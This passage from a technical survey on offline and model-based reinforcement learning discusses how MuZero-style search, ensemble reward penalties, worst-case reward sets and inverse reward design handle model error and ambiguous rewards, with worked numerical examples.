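MuZero's rescaling complicates the use of penalties, because penalizing one move can change the scaled values of others. For example, three moves with averages of 5, 4 and 0 have scaled values of 1, 0.8 and 0. If a penalty lowers the worst average to −20, the second move's scaled value rises to 0.96, and the search favors the best move over the second less strongly.

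### How well the model predicts unfamiliar behaviour

He et al. trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the real environment gave. This measure leaves out the value head, so it tests predicted rewards on latent states the model generated.

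The predictions were nearly perfect over very short horizons, but the errors grew steadily as the horizon approached the number of steps used in training (10 in the control tasks and 5 in Breakout). This happened even for the policy that had collected the data, so the models are not fully value-equivalent for familiar behaviour.

He and colleagues scored every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two environments. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In the two control tasks, models saved early in training also made large errors when evaluating the same agent's later policies. If a model does not predict a higher value for a better policy, searching longer in that model will not help to find that policy.

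To measure the effect on planning, He et al. replaced the value head in the search with random play inside the model. In a second version, free search, they also replaced the policy head's probabilities with equal ones. Free search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did far worse than the same search with the true simulator. With the policy head restored and enough simulations, the search beat the policy head alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

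These tests probably exaggerate the harm in normal use, because MuZero's ordinary search does not use random play. Random play consists largely of unlikely action sequences, where the model is least accurate.

### The policy head as a source of caution

The policy head helps because it steers the search towards actions the agent often takes, which the model predicts better. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues found that after 2,000 training steps, prediction errors along the simulated paths were smaller when the policy head guided the search than when all actions had equal priors.

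This effect can be strong under MuZero's selection formula. Suppose the favourite action keeps a scaled value of 0.5 and untried actions start at 0. Without the exploration noise that MuZero adds during training, the search first tries an alternative with a prior of 20 per cent after about ten simulations, and one with a prior of 1 per cent after about 1,600. Since 1,600 is at least twice MuZero's usual number of simulations per move, an overestimate behind the 1 per cent action would not affect the search.

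In board games, Schrittwieser and colleagues block illegal moves only at the current position. Deeper in the tree, MuZero relies on its policy head to avoid them. The search can in principle consider illegal moves there, but the policy head quickly learns not to propose moves that never occur in its training data.

Jean-Bastien Grill and colleagues showed in 2020 that the search's visit counts approximately solve a regularised problem, in which the agent maximises value but is penalised for departing from the policy head's probabilities. This penalty is a form of pessimism that uses no uncertainty estimate. The term that keeps Dreamer 4 close to human play has a similar form.

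Unlike an uncertainty penalty, the caution that the policy head adds weakens as the search grows, because the predicted values eventually outweigh the prior. This did little harm in Schrittwieser and colleagues' tests. Atari scores rose until about 100 simulations per move and declined only slightly beyond that. In Go, longer searches kept helping, up to about 100 times the thinking time used in training.

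The prior also doesn't correct an overestimated value that follows a familiar action. It can reinforce the error, because the search visits an overrated action more often and the policy head then learns to give that action a higher probability. With a fixed dataset, the agent can't try the action and observe the lower reward that would correct the estimate.

### MuZero on fixed datasets

*Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) introduced MuZero Unplugged, a version of MuZero trained on fixed datasets entirely through Reanalyse, the step that BMPC also uses to refresh old targets.

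MuZero has no pessimism term, yet its median score was 265 per cent on 46 Atari games after training on 200 million recorded frames from each. A score of 100 per cent matches the agent that produced the data. The best competing method, critic-regularised regression, reached 156 per cent, and imitation with MuZero's network reached 54 per cent. Search helped both in training and in play. The median fell to 203 per cent when the agent acted from the trained policy head alone, and to 170 per cent when the policy head was trained to copy recorded actions but the agent still searched during play.

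The results were weaker with little data. On a pole-balancing task with 40 recorded episodes, MuZero Unplugged scored 343, while the best baseline scored 869. The team attributes this to overfitting in the model and value function. With 1 per cent of the Atari data, MuZero Unplugged easily beat three other methods on Asterix, Breakout and Seaquest but had the lowest score on Pong. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that the reward head cannot learn the right reward for an action that never appears in the data. They leave it to future work to combine the method with penalties like those of MOPO and MOReL.

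Such a penalty inside the search would change the policy's training targets but not the value's, because MuZero Unplugged's value head learns from five recorded rewards and a later value estimate.

In *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) examined when MuZero Unplugged fails. On three small control tasks, it performed worse when the data were scarce, the dynamics network was too small, or the search ran too few simulations. Deep search also hurt performance, and limiting its depth recovered much of the loss, which suggests that errors build up along the search path. In a ball-catching game where half the recorded actions had been replaced at random, MuZero Unplugged scored 0.40 out of 1.

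Their alternative, ROSMO, looks only one step ahead. It raises or lowers the probability of each action according to

$$p(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\big[\hat r+\gamma\hat v(s')-\hat v(s)\big],$$

and an extra training term favours recorded actions that look better than average. ROSMO scored 0.92 in the noisy catching game. On 12 Atari games it reached 194 per cent, compared with 151 per cent for MuZero Unplugged, which ran with a smaller network and only 20 simulations per search.

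ROSMO limits how far the agent can plan using unreliable predictions, but it still uses one predicted reward and one predicted value without a penalty. Liu and colleagues mention penalising predicted rewards for unfamiliar actions as a possible extension. They also tried MOReL's hard stop with a Dreamer-style world model on Ms. Pac-Man. This combination scored 1,476, while MuZero Unplugged scored 4,539 and ROSMO 5,020. The world models and training procedures differed, so this comparison on one game is weak evidence about the hard stop itself.

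StarCraft II is a much harder test than Atari, with about $10^{26}$ possible actions per step compared with at most 18. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) trained agents on 1.4 million human games. Methods that kept re-estimating the value of the policy they were learning, including MuZero Unplugged, all failed to beat plain imitation. The successful agents first learned to predict what human players do and how often they win from each position. They then kept those value estimates fixed and used them to improve the policy, either during training or while playing. The estimates only have to be accurate for behaviour in the data, so this method also provides caution without measuring uncertainty.

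### An explicit penalty on the edge reward

Chen, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put a penalty directly into the tree. Their world models predict a robot's physical state, which avoids the problem of incomparable latent vectors. The agent, BA-MCTS, trains an ensemble of paired dynamics and reward models and assigns each pair a probability. After every step, it raises the probability of the pairs that predicted the step well. This lowered the error in predicted rewards in imagined rollouts on 10 of 12 D4RL datasets.

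The search replaces each edge reward $r$ with

$$r-\lambda\,\operatorname{std}_i\big[r_i+\gamma\,Q(s'_i,a')\big],$$

where $r_i$ and $s'_i$ are the reward and next state that pair $i$ predicts. This resembles MOBILE's penalty and has the same blind spot for errors in the shared value function, but it also includes disagreement between reward models.

BA-MCTS averaged 80.3 on the 12 datasets, against 76.5 for MOBILE in Chen and colleagues' own runs. A separate experiment shows how much pessimism contributed, though it used the penalty from Lu and colleagues' agent instead of the formula above:

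| Agent | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 74.5 | 60.6 |
| No tree search | 71.1 | 55.4 |

Removing the penalty lowered scores by about 14 points with tree search and 16 without it, so search did little to replace explicit pessimism. The effect varied widely. Without the penalty, the search agent's score fell from 76.2 to 26.6 on halfcheetah medium-expert but rose from 96.7 to 104.4 on hopper medium.

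Chen and colleagues also tested Sampled EfficientZero, a MuZero variant for continuous actions, on the same datasets, and it performed far worse. They point out that MuZero uses a single latent model and does not explicitly account for uncertainty in its dynamics or reward predictions. This may partly explain the gap, but the variant also learned its model and policy together and used settings chosen for online learning.

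### Carrying uncertainty through the backups

A method that does work with MuZero's latent model comes from Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*. It estimates the variance of each predicted reward and leaf value, and backs these variances up the tree alongside the returns. For a path of $T$ steps,

$$\operatorname{Var}[G]=\sum_{j=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{2j}\operatorname{Var}[\hat r_j]+\gamma^{2T}\operatorname{Var}[\hat v_T].$$

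This assumes independent errors, as in the last row of the two-move example. If the errors may be correlated, the method can add standard deviations instead.

When many simulations pass through the same action, the search averages their standard deviations. If fifty simulations each have a standard deviation of 5, the uncertainty stays at 5. Treating the simulations as independent would reduce it to about 0.7, which would be wrong because the same network made all fifty predictions.

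Oren and colleagues estimate the reward variance by counting visits or by using random network distillation, in which one network is trained to match the output of a fixed random network and makes larger errors on unfamiliar inputs. Neither technique requires an ensemble or a prediction of the next observation. But both measure novelty, so they would not detect a reward head's errors in familiar situations.

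The search then selects actions by $Q+\beta\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the backed-up uncertainty. With a positive $\beta$ the search favours uncertain actions, and with a negative $\beta$ it avoids them. The experiments used a positive $\beta$ to test exploration. In Deep Sea, a grid where only one corner gives a reward, the method solved tasks that ordinary MuZero practically could not. It also learned faster than a version that estimated uncertainty without searching, which suggests that the backups improve the estimate.

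Oren and colleagues propose a negative $\beta$ for offline learning and for Reanalyse, but do not test it. The nearest evidence comes from other agents. Van Wolfswinkel penalised reward disagreement during tree search in a small Breakout experiment. In 2026, Evers added a pessimistic version of Reanalyse to a TD-MPC-style planner, with mixed results.

Changing the sign of $\beta$ also doesn't preserve the method's guarantee. With known dynamics and unbiased reward estimates, Oren and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the best achievable return holds with a chosen probability. The proof requires the estimate to be reliable only for the optimal policy, which does not depend on the errors in the data. A cautious planner needs a lower bound for the policy it selects, and it selects that policy partly because the estimated return was high. The bound would therefore have to hold for all candidate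 policies at once, which generally requires a larger penalty.

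## What worst-case reward methods guarantee

Worst-case reward methods provide a lower bound on return that holds for every candidate policy at once. They start from a reward set $\mathcal R$, a collection of reward functions that could be the true one, and choose the policy whose return is highest under the least favourable member:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{R\in\mathcal R}\;J_R(\pi).$$

Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ when the reward function is $R$. For now, suppose that the agent knows the dynamics.

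### The basic guarantee

Let $R^*$ be the true reward function. If $R^*$ belongs to the reward set, then for every policy $\pi$

$$\begin{aligned}J_{R^*}(\hat\pi)&\ge\min_{R\in\mathcal R}J_R(\hat\pi)\\&\ge\min_{R\in\mathcal R}J_R(\pi).\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because the true reward function is at least as favourable as the least favourable member of the set. The second holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest worst-case return. The agent can calculate that worst-case return before it acts, and its true return will be at least as high.

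A wider search makes the optimiser's curse worse, but it cannot break this bound and can only raise it.

The bound can still be too low to be useful. Suppose the best policy has a true return of 100, and the least favourable reward function in the set gives it 70. The second line then guarantees that $\hat\pi$ earns at least 70. Adding a reward function that gives every policy a return of $-1{,}000$ lowers the guarantee to $-1{,}000$.

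### Planning against an adversary

In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) studied a robot that must cross a building while an opponent places hidden cameras. Each camera placement defines a different cost function over locations, so the set of allowed placements serves as the reward set. The robot cannot detect the cameras, so it can't change its route in response.

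Returns are linear in visit counts, so with finitely many reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_k$ the problem is a linear programme: choose achievable visit counts $F$ and the largest number $z$ such that

$$\sum_{s,a}R_i(s,a)\,F(s,a)\ge z\quad\text{for every } i.$$

The best policy may have to be random. Suppose the robot can take either of two corridors and the opponent puts a camera in one of them. If the robot always takes the same corridor, in the worst case the camera always sees it. If it tosses a coin to choose, the camera sees it half the time, whichever corridor the opponent picks.

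This example also shows why an ordinary planner may not be enough. If the opponent places the camera by coin toss, both corridors have the same expected cost, so a planner that minimises expected cost could settle on one corridor and lose the protection of choosing at random.

McMahan and colleagues' faster algorithm uses ordinary planners only as a subroutine. It solves the game for a short list of routes and a short list of camera placements. It then adds the best route against the current mix of placements and the best placement against the current mix of routes, and repeats both steps until neither list grows. On a map with 92 possible placements, this took 18 seconds, compared with 8,713 seconds for solving the linear programme directly, which was slow partly because the computer ran short of memory.

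The method does not require a real opponent. In another example from McMahan and colleagues, three judges score a welding robot. One cares most about speed, one about power consumption and one about precision. A worst-case policy maximises the lowest of the three scores.

### Measuring against a demonstrator

Maximising the worst-case return can make an agent timid. In this example, the reward set contains two reward functions, A and B:

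| Policy | Return under A | Return under B | Worst return | Worst gain over demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's route | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New route | 11 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Stay put | 4 | 4 | 4 | −6 |

An agent that maximises its worst-case return stays put, even though the new route beats the demonstrator's route under both reward functions. If it instead maximises its worst-case gain over the demonstrator, it takes the new route and is guaranteed to earn at least 1 more than the demonstrator, whichever reward function is true.

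Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, use this relative version. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, and solve

$$\max_\pi\min_{R\in\mathcal R}\big[J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_E)\big],$$

where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. Copying the demonstrator gives a gain of zero under every reward function, so the best worst-case gain cannot be negative.

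Whether the agent can do better than the demonstrator depends on what the designer knows about the reward. In a driving simulator, Syed and Schapire assumed only that speed was good and that collisions and leaving the road were bad. One demonstrator drove slowly, had 2.23 collisions per second and left the road 8 times per second. The learned policy drove at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road. If the designer doesn't know whether each feature is good or bad, the guaranteed gain over the demonstrator is zero, and the agent copies even a bad demonstrator.

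Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, compare the agent with the best policy for each reward function instead of with a demonstrator. A policy's regret under $R$ is how much less return it gets than the best policy for $R$. Their method chooses the policy whose largest regret over the reward set is smallest. If that regret is $\delta$, no policy can outperform the chosen one by more than $\delta$ under the true reward. If the three policies in the table were the only ones available, their largest regrets would be 3, 1 and 7, so this method would also choose the new route.

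Minimax regret is harder to compute. To find a policy's largest regret, Regan and Boutilier's exact method needs a binary variable for every state-action pair, so it works only for small problems. An approximation was much faster and had small errors.

They also used regret to decide which rewards to ask a person about. In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, their agent found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 yes-no questions on average. The reward intervals still had 68 per cent of their original total width, because many of the rewards had no effect on which policy was best.

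### When a reward penalty is a worst-case method

Suppose the agent knows only that each true reward lies within $u(s,a)$ of the prediction $\hat r(s,a)$, and that each reward can take any value in its interval whatever the others are. Visit counts are never negative, so the lowest return for any policy occurs when every reward is at the bottom of its interval:

$$\min_{R\in\mathcal R}J_R(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}F^\pi(s,a)\,\big[\hat r(s,a)-u(s,a)\big].$$

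The worst-case reward function is $\hat r-u$ for every policy, so ordinary planning with this penalised reward solves the worst-case problem exactly, without needing a random policy. Subtracting $\lambda$ standard deviations from the predicted reward is a worst-case reward method for intervals that extend $\lambda$ standard deviations either side of the prediction.

The guarantee holds only if every interval contains its true reward. With 1,000 state-action pairs, about 50 true rewards would fall outside their 95 per cent intervals, and about half of those rewards would be overestimated, which a planner could exploit. If the errors are normally distributed, widening each interval from about 2 standard deviations on each side to about 4 is enough to give at least a 95 per cent chance that all 1,000 are correct.

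A reward penalty gives the worst return, not the worst gain over a demonstrator. For the same intervals, the worst gain is

$$\sum_{s,a}\hat r\,(F^\pi-F^{\pi_E})-\sum_{s,a}u\,\big|F^\pi-F^{\pi_E}\big|.$$

This formula penalises uncertainty only where the agent's visits differ from the demonstrator's. Subtracting $u$ from every reward also penalises the parts of the route that the agent and demonstrator share. This subtraction can therefore lead the agent to choose a worse route over the demonstrated one because its rewards are more certain.

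### When reward errors are linked

Treating every reward as independent exaggerates the danger when one unknown quantity affects several rewards. Suppose a trading agent whose reward is in dollars can earn 100 euros at one step and pay 95 euros at the next. The exchange rate is unknown but the same at both steps, between 0.80 and 1.20 dollars per euro. The profit is 5 euros, so the true return is between 4 and 6 dollars.

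If each step has its own interval, the worst case can combine the low rate for the income with the high rate for the payment. The penalised return is then $80-114=-34$, so the agent does nothing. The bound is correct, since the true return is above $-34$, but it makes the agent reject a guaranteed profit.

No fixed penalty on each step can give the exact worst case for every plan. A plan does worst at the low rate if it earns more euros than it spends, and at the high rate if it spends more. The agent has to know the whole plan to tell which rate is worse, so per-step and whole-plan pessimism can lead to different choices.

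Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give an exact penalty for one kind of linked error. They assume that the reward is $\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ is a known list of features and $\theta$ an unknown list of weights, which the agent estimates from people's comparisons. The reward set contains all weights close enough to the estimate $\hat\theta$, with less room in directions that the comparisons cover well. When the agent makes a single choice in each state, the worst-case return over this set is

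$$\hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi-v)-f\,\big\lVert(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)\big\rVert.$$

Here $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the policy's average feature vector, $\Sigma$ records which feature differences the comparisons cover, $f$ sets the size of the set, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the formula defined. The penalty depends on the policy's features averaged across situations, so errors that cancel across situations do not increase the penalty.

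The vector $v$ is a reference point, which the method needs because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

They also construct a case in which the plain estimate keeps failing, however much data the agent has:

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
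| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Of the $n$ comparisons, all but one are between actions 1 and 2, and the last is between actions 2 and 3. People's answers are noisy, so about 27 per cent of the time the last answer wrongly favours action 2. The plain estimate then gives the first feature a positive weight and usually leads the agent to choose action 1 or 2, for a loss of at least 1. The average loss is at least 0.1 for any $n>1$.

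The pessimistic method avoids this because one comparison gives little information about the first feature. Its penalty on actions 1 and 2 stays roughly constant as $n$ grows, while its penalty on action 4 shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Action 4 appears in none of the comparisons, but the features of actions 1 and 2 differ by exactly those of action 4, so the data cover it well. A method that penalized unfamiliar actions would have avoided action 4.

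Zhu and colleagues extend the result to tasks with many steps only when the agent knows the transition probabilities, because it needs them to calculate each policy's average features. They also note that it may not be possible to implement the algorithm directly when the reward is a neural network, and suggest approximations such as keeping the policy close to the original one.

### Inverse reward design and the lava example

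The reward set can also come from a reward function that the designer wrote. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats that function as evidence about what the designer wants. In its example, a robot has to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The designer tests the reward function on maps without lava and does not think to penalise lava. A robot that follows this function literally may drive straight through lava.

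The robot should instead ask which true reward functions would make the designer's choice a sensible one in the training environment. If $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature vector of the behaviour that the written reward produces there, the probability of true weights $w$ is

$$P(w\mid\text{written reward})\;\propto\;P(w)\,\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}.$$

$P(w)$ is the robot's prior belief, $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards, and $Z(w)$ adjusts for how well alternative rewards would have done. No behaviour in training touches lava, so the robot's belief about lava's weight stays as wide as the prior, and lava could be harmless or disastrous.

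The robot then draws sample weights from this distribution and plans for the worst of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that taking the worst sample separately at each step was more robust than taking one worst sample for the whole route. They suspect this is because a limited number of samples may include none that rates every dangerous terrain badly. For example, suppose each sample has a 10 per cent chance of rating each of two dangerous terrains badly, independently. Then 50 samples will almost certainly include a bad rating for each terrain, but the chance that at least one sample rates both badly is only about 40 per cent.

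Worst-case planning also needs a reference point here. If the designer shifts the features so that one action's features are all zero, that action scores zero under every sample. The robot will then choose that action unless the alternative scores above zero under every sample. In preliminary tests, the best reference point was the average behaviour in training, which has much the same role as Syed and Schapire's demonstrator.

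In the experiments, the robot avoided lava even when it received 50 raw numbers for each square and had no lava detector. Every method did worse when the written reward depended on a classifier that had to label each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could mistake lava for a target, and the reward was no longer a linear function of the observations.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, such as an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method also needs a prior that includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. For instance, if the robot saw only the colour values of each square, a linear reward probably couldn't express what the designer wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the further assumption that the robot knows which reward functions the designer could have chosen and how an agent would behave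 under each. According to *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), the robot can take the worst case per state or per trajectory, or compare each state with baseline features.

### Pessimism over whole world models

In the methods so far, the agent knows the dynamics and is uncertain only about the reward. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) make the agent uncertain about both. Their idealised agent considers a countable collection of world models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the full history. It keeps models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, such as 0.95. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected return across these models is highest.

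A pessimistic agent would explore very little, so it can let a mentor choose an action. It is more likely to defer when the mentor seems able to earn much more reward than the agent's own pessimistic estimate. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and the chance of deferring falls towards zero.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be such an event, and let $\mu$ be the true environment. Consider a model $\mu_E$ that matches $\mu$ until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. While $E$ has not happened, no observation can distinguish the two models, so the evidence never counts against $\mu_E$ relative to the truth. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps $\mu_E$ in its set, and the worst-case value of causing $E$ is zero. The agent then does something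 else, or defers to the mentor if every option has a worst-case value of zero. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior probability of $\mu_E$. The designer does not have to describe $E$ or recognise it as dangerous.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If $\mu_E$ has a prior probability of one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee needs $\beta=0.99999999$. The agent must then include in its worst case almost every model that its data have not ruled out, including models in which a harmless new action ends all reward.

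The agent can still improve on its mentor in familiar ways. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, with a reward of 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. No matter how pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

The proofs assume that the collection contains the true environment and that this environment's rewards stay above some positive minimum. The collection must also contain $\mu_E$, which limits how hard $E$ can be to compute. If the collection is broad enough to make these assumptions plausible, no practical computer could run the agent. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

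### What has to hold

The max-min guarantee applies to an actual agent under four conditions.

1. **The reward set contains the true reward.** If the closest member of the set is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ at every state and action, the lower bound falls by up to the usual $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. In Syed and Schapire's relative version the loss is twice that, because the demonstrator's return is also uncertain. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the agent could do worse than the guarantee by 2.
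2. **The agent knows the dynamics or hedges against errors in them.** Syed and Schapire send rarely observed state-action pairs to a "dead state", much like MOReL's HALT. Another option is to subtract a dynamics penalty that satisfies the conditions of MOPO's bound.
3. **The optimiser finds the worst case.** If it fails to find the best policy, the agent may earn less than it could have, but the lower bound still holds for the policy it returns. If it fails to find the least favourable reward for that policy, the calculated bound is too high and the agent's true return can fall below it. Sampling a few reward functions from a large set carries this risk.
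4. **The agent acts by the policy that the optimiser returned.** The bound belongs to that policy, including any randomness in it. It does not cover a second network trained to imitate the policy, or a planner that replaces some of its actions with ones that score higher on unpenalised predictions.

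## Whether a learned reward head restores the guarantee

Subtracting a penalty from a reward head's prediction gives a valid worst-case bound if the true reward is never more than the penalty below the prediction. A learned reward head can meet this condition in situations the data do not cover if the penalty there is large enough. The head fails to meet it where the recorded rewards are wrong, or where every head in an ensemble makes the same mistake. The protection also depends on whether the agent uses its reward head when it acts.

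### Rewards that agree on the data and differ elsewhere

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define a worst-case property for agents that learn from recorded rewards. Let $\tilde r$ be the recorded rewards, or labels. The reward set contains every function that matches the labels on the data and takes any value between $-R$ and 1 elsewhere:

$$\mathcal R_R(\tilde r)=\{\bar r:\ \bar r=\tilde r\ \text{on the data support},\ \ -R\le\bar r\le 1\ \text{everywhere}\}.$$

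An algorithm is $R$-admissible if, with high probability, it returns a single policy $\hat\pi$ such that for every policy $\pi$

$$\max_{\bar r\in\mathcal R_R(\tilde r)}\big[J_{\bar r}(\pi)-J_{\bar r}(\hat\pi)\big]\le\mathcal E(\pi).$$

The error $\mathcal E(\pi)$ shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, as long as the data cover everything $\pi$ does. A single policy therefore does almost as well as any covered policy under every reward function in the set. If $\pi$ is the policy that collected the data, this resembles Syed and Schapire's guarantee that the agent will not do worse than its demonstrator.

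Li and colleagues prove this property for a variant of MOReL that learns the reward. The variant considers all the models that fit the data well, and treats a state-action pair as known only if any two of them satisfy

$$|r_1(s,a)-r_2(s,a)|+\gamma V_{\max}\,D_{TV}\big(T_1(s,a),T_2(s,a)\big)\le\xi,\qquad V_{\max}=\frac{R}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance and $\xi$ is a small threshold. Once the agent reaches an unknown pair, it receives a reward of $-R$ or lower at that step and every later step.

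The proof compares returns in this pessimistic process with returns in the real environment. The return of $\hat\pi$ cannot be much higher in the process than in the environment, because the process's predictions are nearly right at known pairs and as low as the set allows at unknown ones. The return of a covered policy cannot be much lower in the process, because with plenty of data such a policy rarely reaches an unknown pair. The same argument holds for all the reward functions in the set at once, because they are identical on the data.

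Practical ensembles fall well short of this ideal, as one step of the proof shows. Suppose a model fits the data and predicts a reward of 0.8 at a pair outside the data. Changing that prediction to $-1$ leaves the fit unchanged, and the two versions differ by 1.8, so the pair counts as unknown. This step requires the comparison to include the changed version, but a real ensemble contains only a handful of trained networks, and nothing ensures that one of them predicts $-1$ wherever data are missing.

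The protection also takes a lot of data. For $N$ recorded steps, the bound on the shortfall is proportional to $R\,N^{-1/4}$. Guarding against unrecorded rewards ten times as bad would multiply $R$ by ten, so keeping the same bound would take 10,000 times as much data.

Li and colleagues state the same result for a variant of MOPO with a learned reward, but omit the proof. The result requires a penalty on the order of $V_{\max}$ at every state-action pair outside the data. With $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this penalty is about 100, even though no recorded reward exceeds 1. The penalty MOPO uses in practice has no such minimum.

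If its data contained no lava, as in the inverse reward design example, a robot with this property would stay off lava without needing a theory of what its designer meant. It would also stay off harmless kinds of floor that were missing from its data.

### Wrong labels and favourable data

If a label on the data is wrong, the true reward function lies outside the set and the guarantee does not apply. Li and colleagues tested this case by replacing the rewards in benchmark datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by $-1$. They trained about 16,000 agents. None of the five algorithms they used has a world model, so the results are only indirect evidence about MOPO and MOReL.

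The table compares two of the algorithms, ATAC and CQL, with imitation on D4RL. ATAC trains its policy against a deliberately unfavourable value estimate. Li and colleagues prove that ATAC is admissible but have no such proof for CQL.

| Dataset | Algorithm | Imitation | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker2d medium | ATAC | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
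| walker2d medium-replay | ATAC | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| walker2d expert | ATAC | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| halfcheetah medium-expert | ATAC | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| walker2d medium | CQL | 68.1 | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |

On walker2d medium, ATAC walked better than the imitation policy even when its reward labels favored the opposite of the task, because walker2d recordings end when the robot falls. A pessimistic agent tries to stay where it has data, and it can only do that for long by staying upright. Li and colleagues call this tendency the survival instinct. Halfcheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, so an agent can stay within the data without running well, and wrong labels left ATAC far below imitation on the mixed dataset.

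When training on wrong labels, the team removed the final transitions from the hopper and walker2d recordings, which probably helped because a fall then took the agent outside the data. Had those transitions remained, an agent with negated rewards could have accumulated less negative reward by falling over and ending the episode.

A small grid world shows the mechanism more clearly. An agent has 20 steps to reach a key without touching lava. Of 500 recordings, 100 reach the key, where the agent can stay for the rest of the episode, and 400 end when the agent touches the lava. Imitation copies the majority, touches the lava and gets a return of $-1.19$. A pessimistic method that gives unrecorded situations the lowest possible value reaches the key and gets 0.92, the best possible return. It does so whether the rewards are true, zero, random or negated, so the reward has no effect on its success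 here.

Li and colleagues call data positively biased if every policy that nearly maximises the wrong reward while staying within the data also has a nearly optimal true return. This holds when an optimal policy collected the data or when recording stops whenever things go badly. Data can also be biased the other way, and they warn that even the right reward would not then produce the right behaviour.

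A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a penalised reward was useful. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control. Much of the published evidence for MOPO and MOReL comes from hopper and walker2d, where this control matters most.

### When every head learns "go right"

Correct labels can still leave the goal ambiguous. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. If the coin is at the right end of every recorded level, "reach the coin" and "reach the right end" explain the rewards equally well.

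Suppose the latent state has two features. One is 1 when the agent touches the coin, and the other is 10 when it reaches the end wall. The wall's feature has the higher value because the wall is larger and affects the encoder more. Five linear reward heads start with all their weights at zero. Both features are present in every rewarded state, so training gives all five heads the weights $1/101$ and $10/101$. In a new level with the coin halfway along, each head predicts a reward of 0.01 for the coin and 0.99 for the wall. Because the heads agree, the disagreement penalty is zero whatever its weight.

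Now let the agent compare three plans, where jumping for the coin costs 0.05:

| Plan | Return if the coin is the goal | Return if the right end is the goal | Every head's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run past the coin to the wall | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Take the coin and stop | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Take the coin, then run to the wall | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The penalised planner runs past the coin and earns nothing. A worst-case method whose reward set contains both goals takes the coin and then runs to the wall, for a guaranteed 0.95. Both methods have the same data, but the reward set includes an explanation of that data that none of the penalised planner's heads learned.

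Starting the heads from different random weights can help. Suppose the heads then disagree by 0.1 about the coin and 0.1 about the wall. A head that assigns more reward to the wall must assign less to the coin, because every head has learned that the two together are worth 1. These differences cancel over the whole third plan. With $\lambda=1$, a whole-plan penalty leaves the third plan at 0.95 and lowers the first to 0.89, so the agent takes the coin. A per-step penalty adds the two disagreements and lowers the third plan to 0.75, so the agent still runs past the coin.

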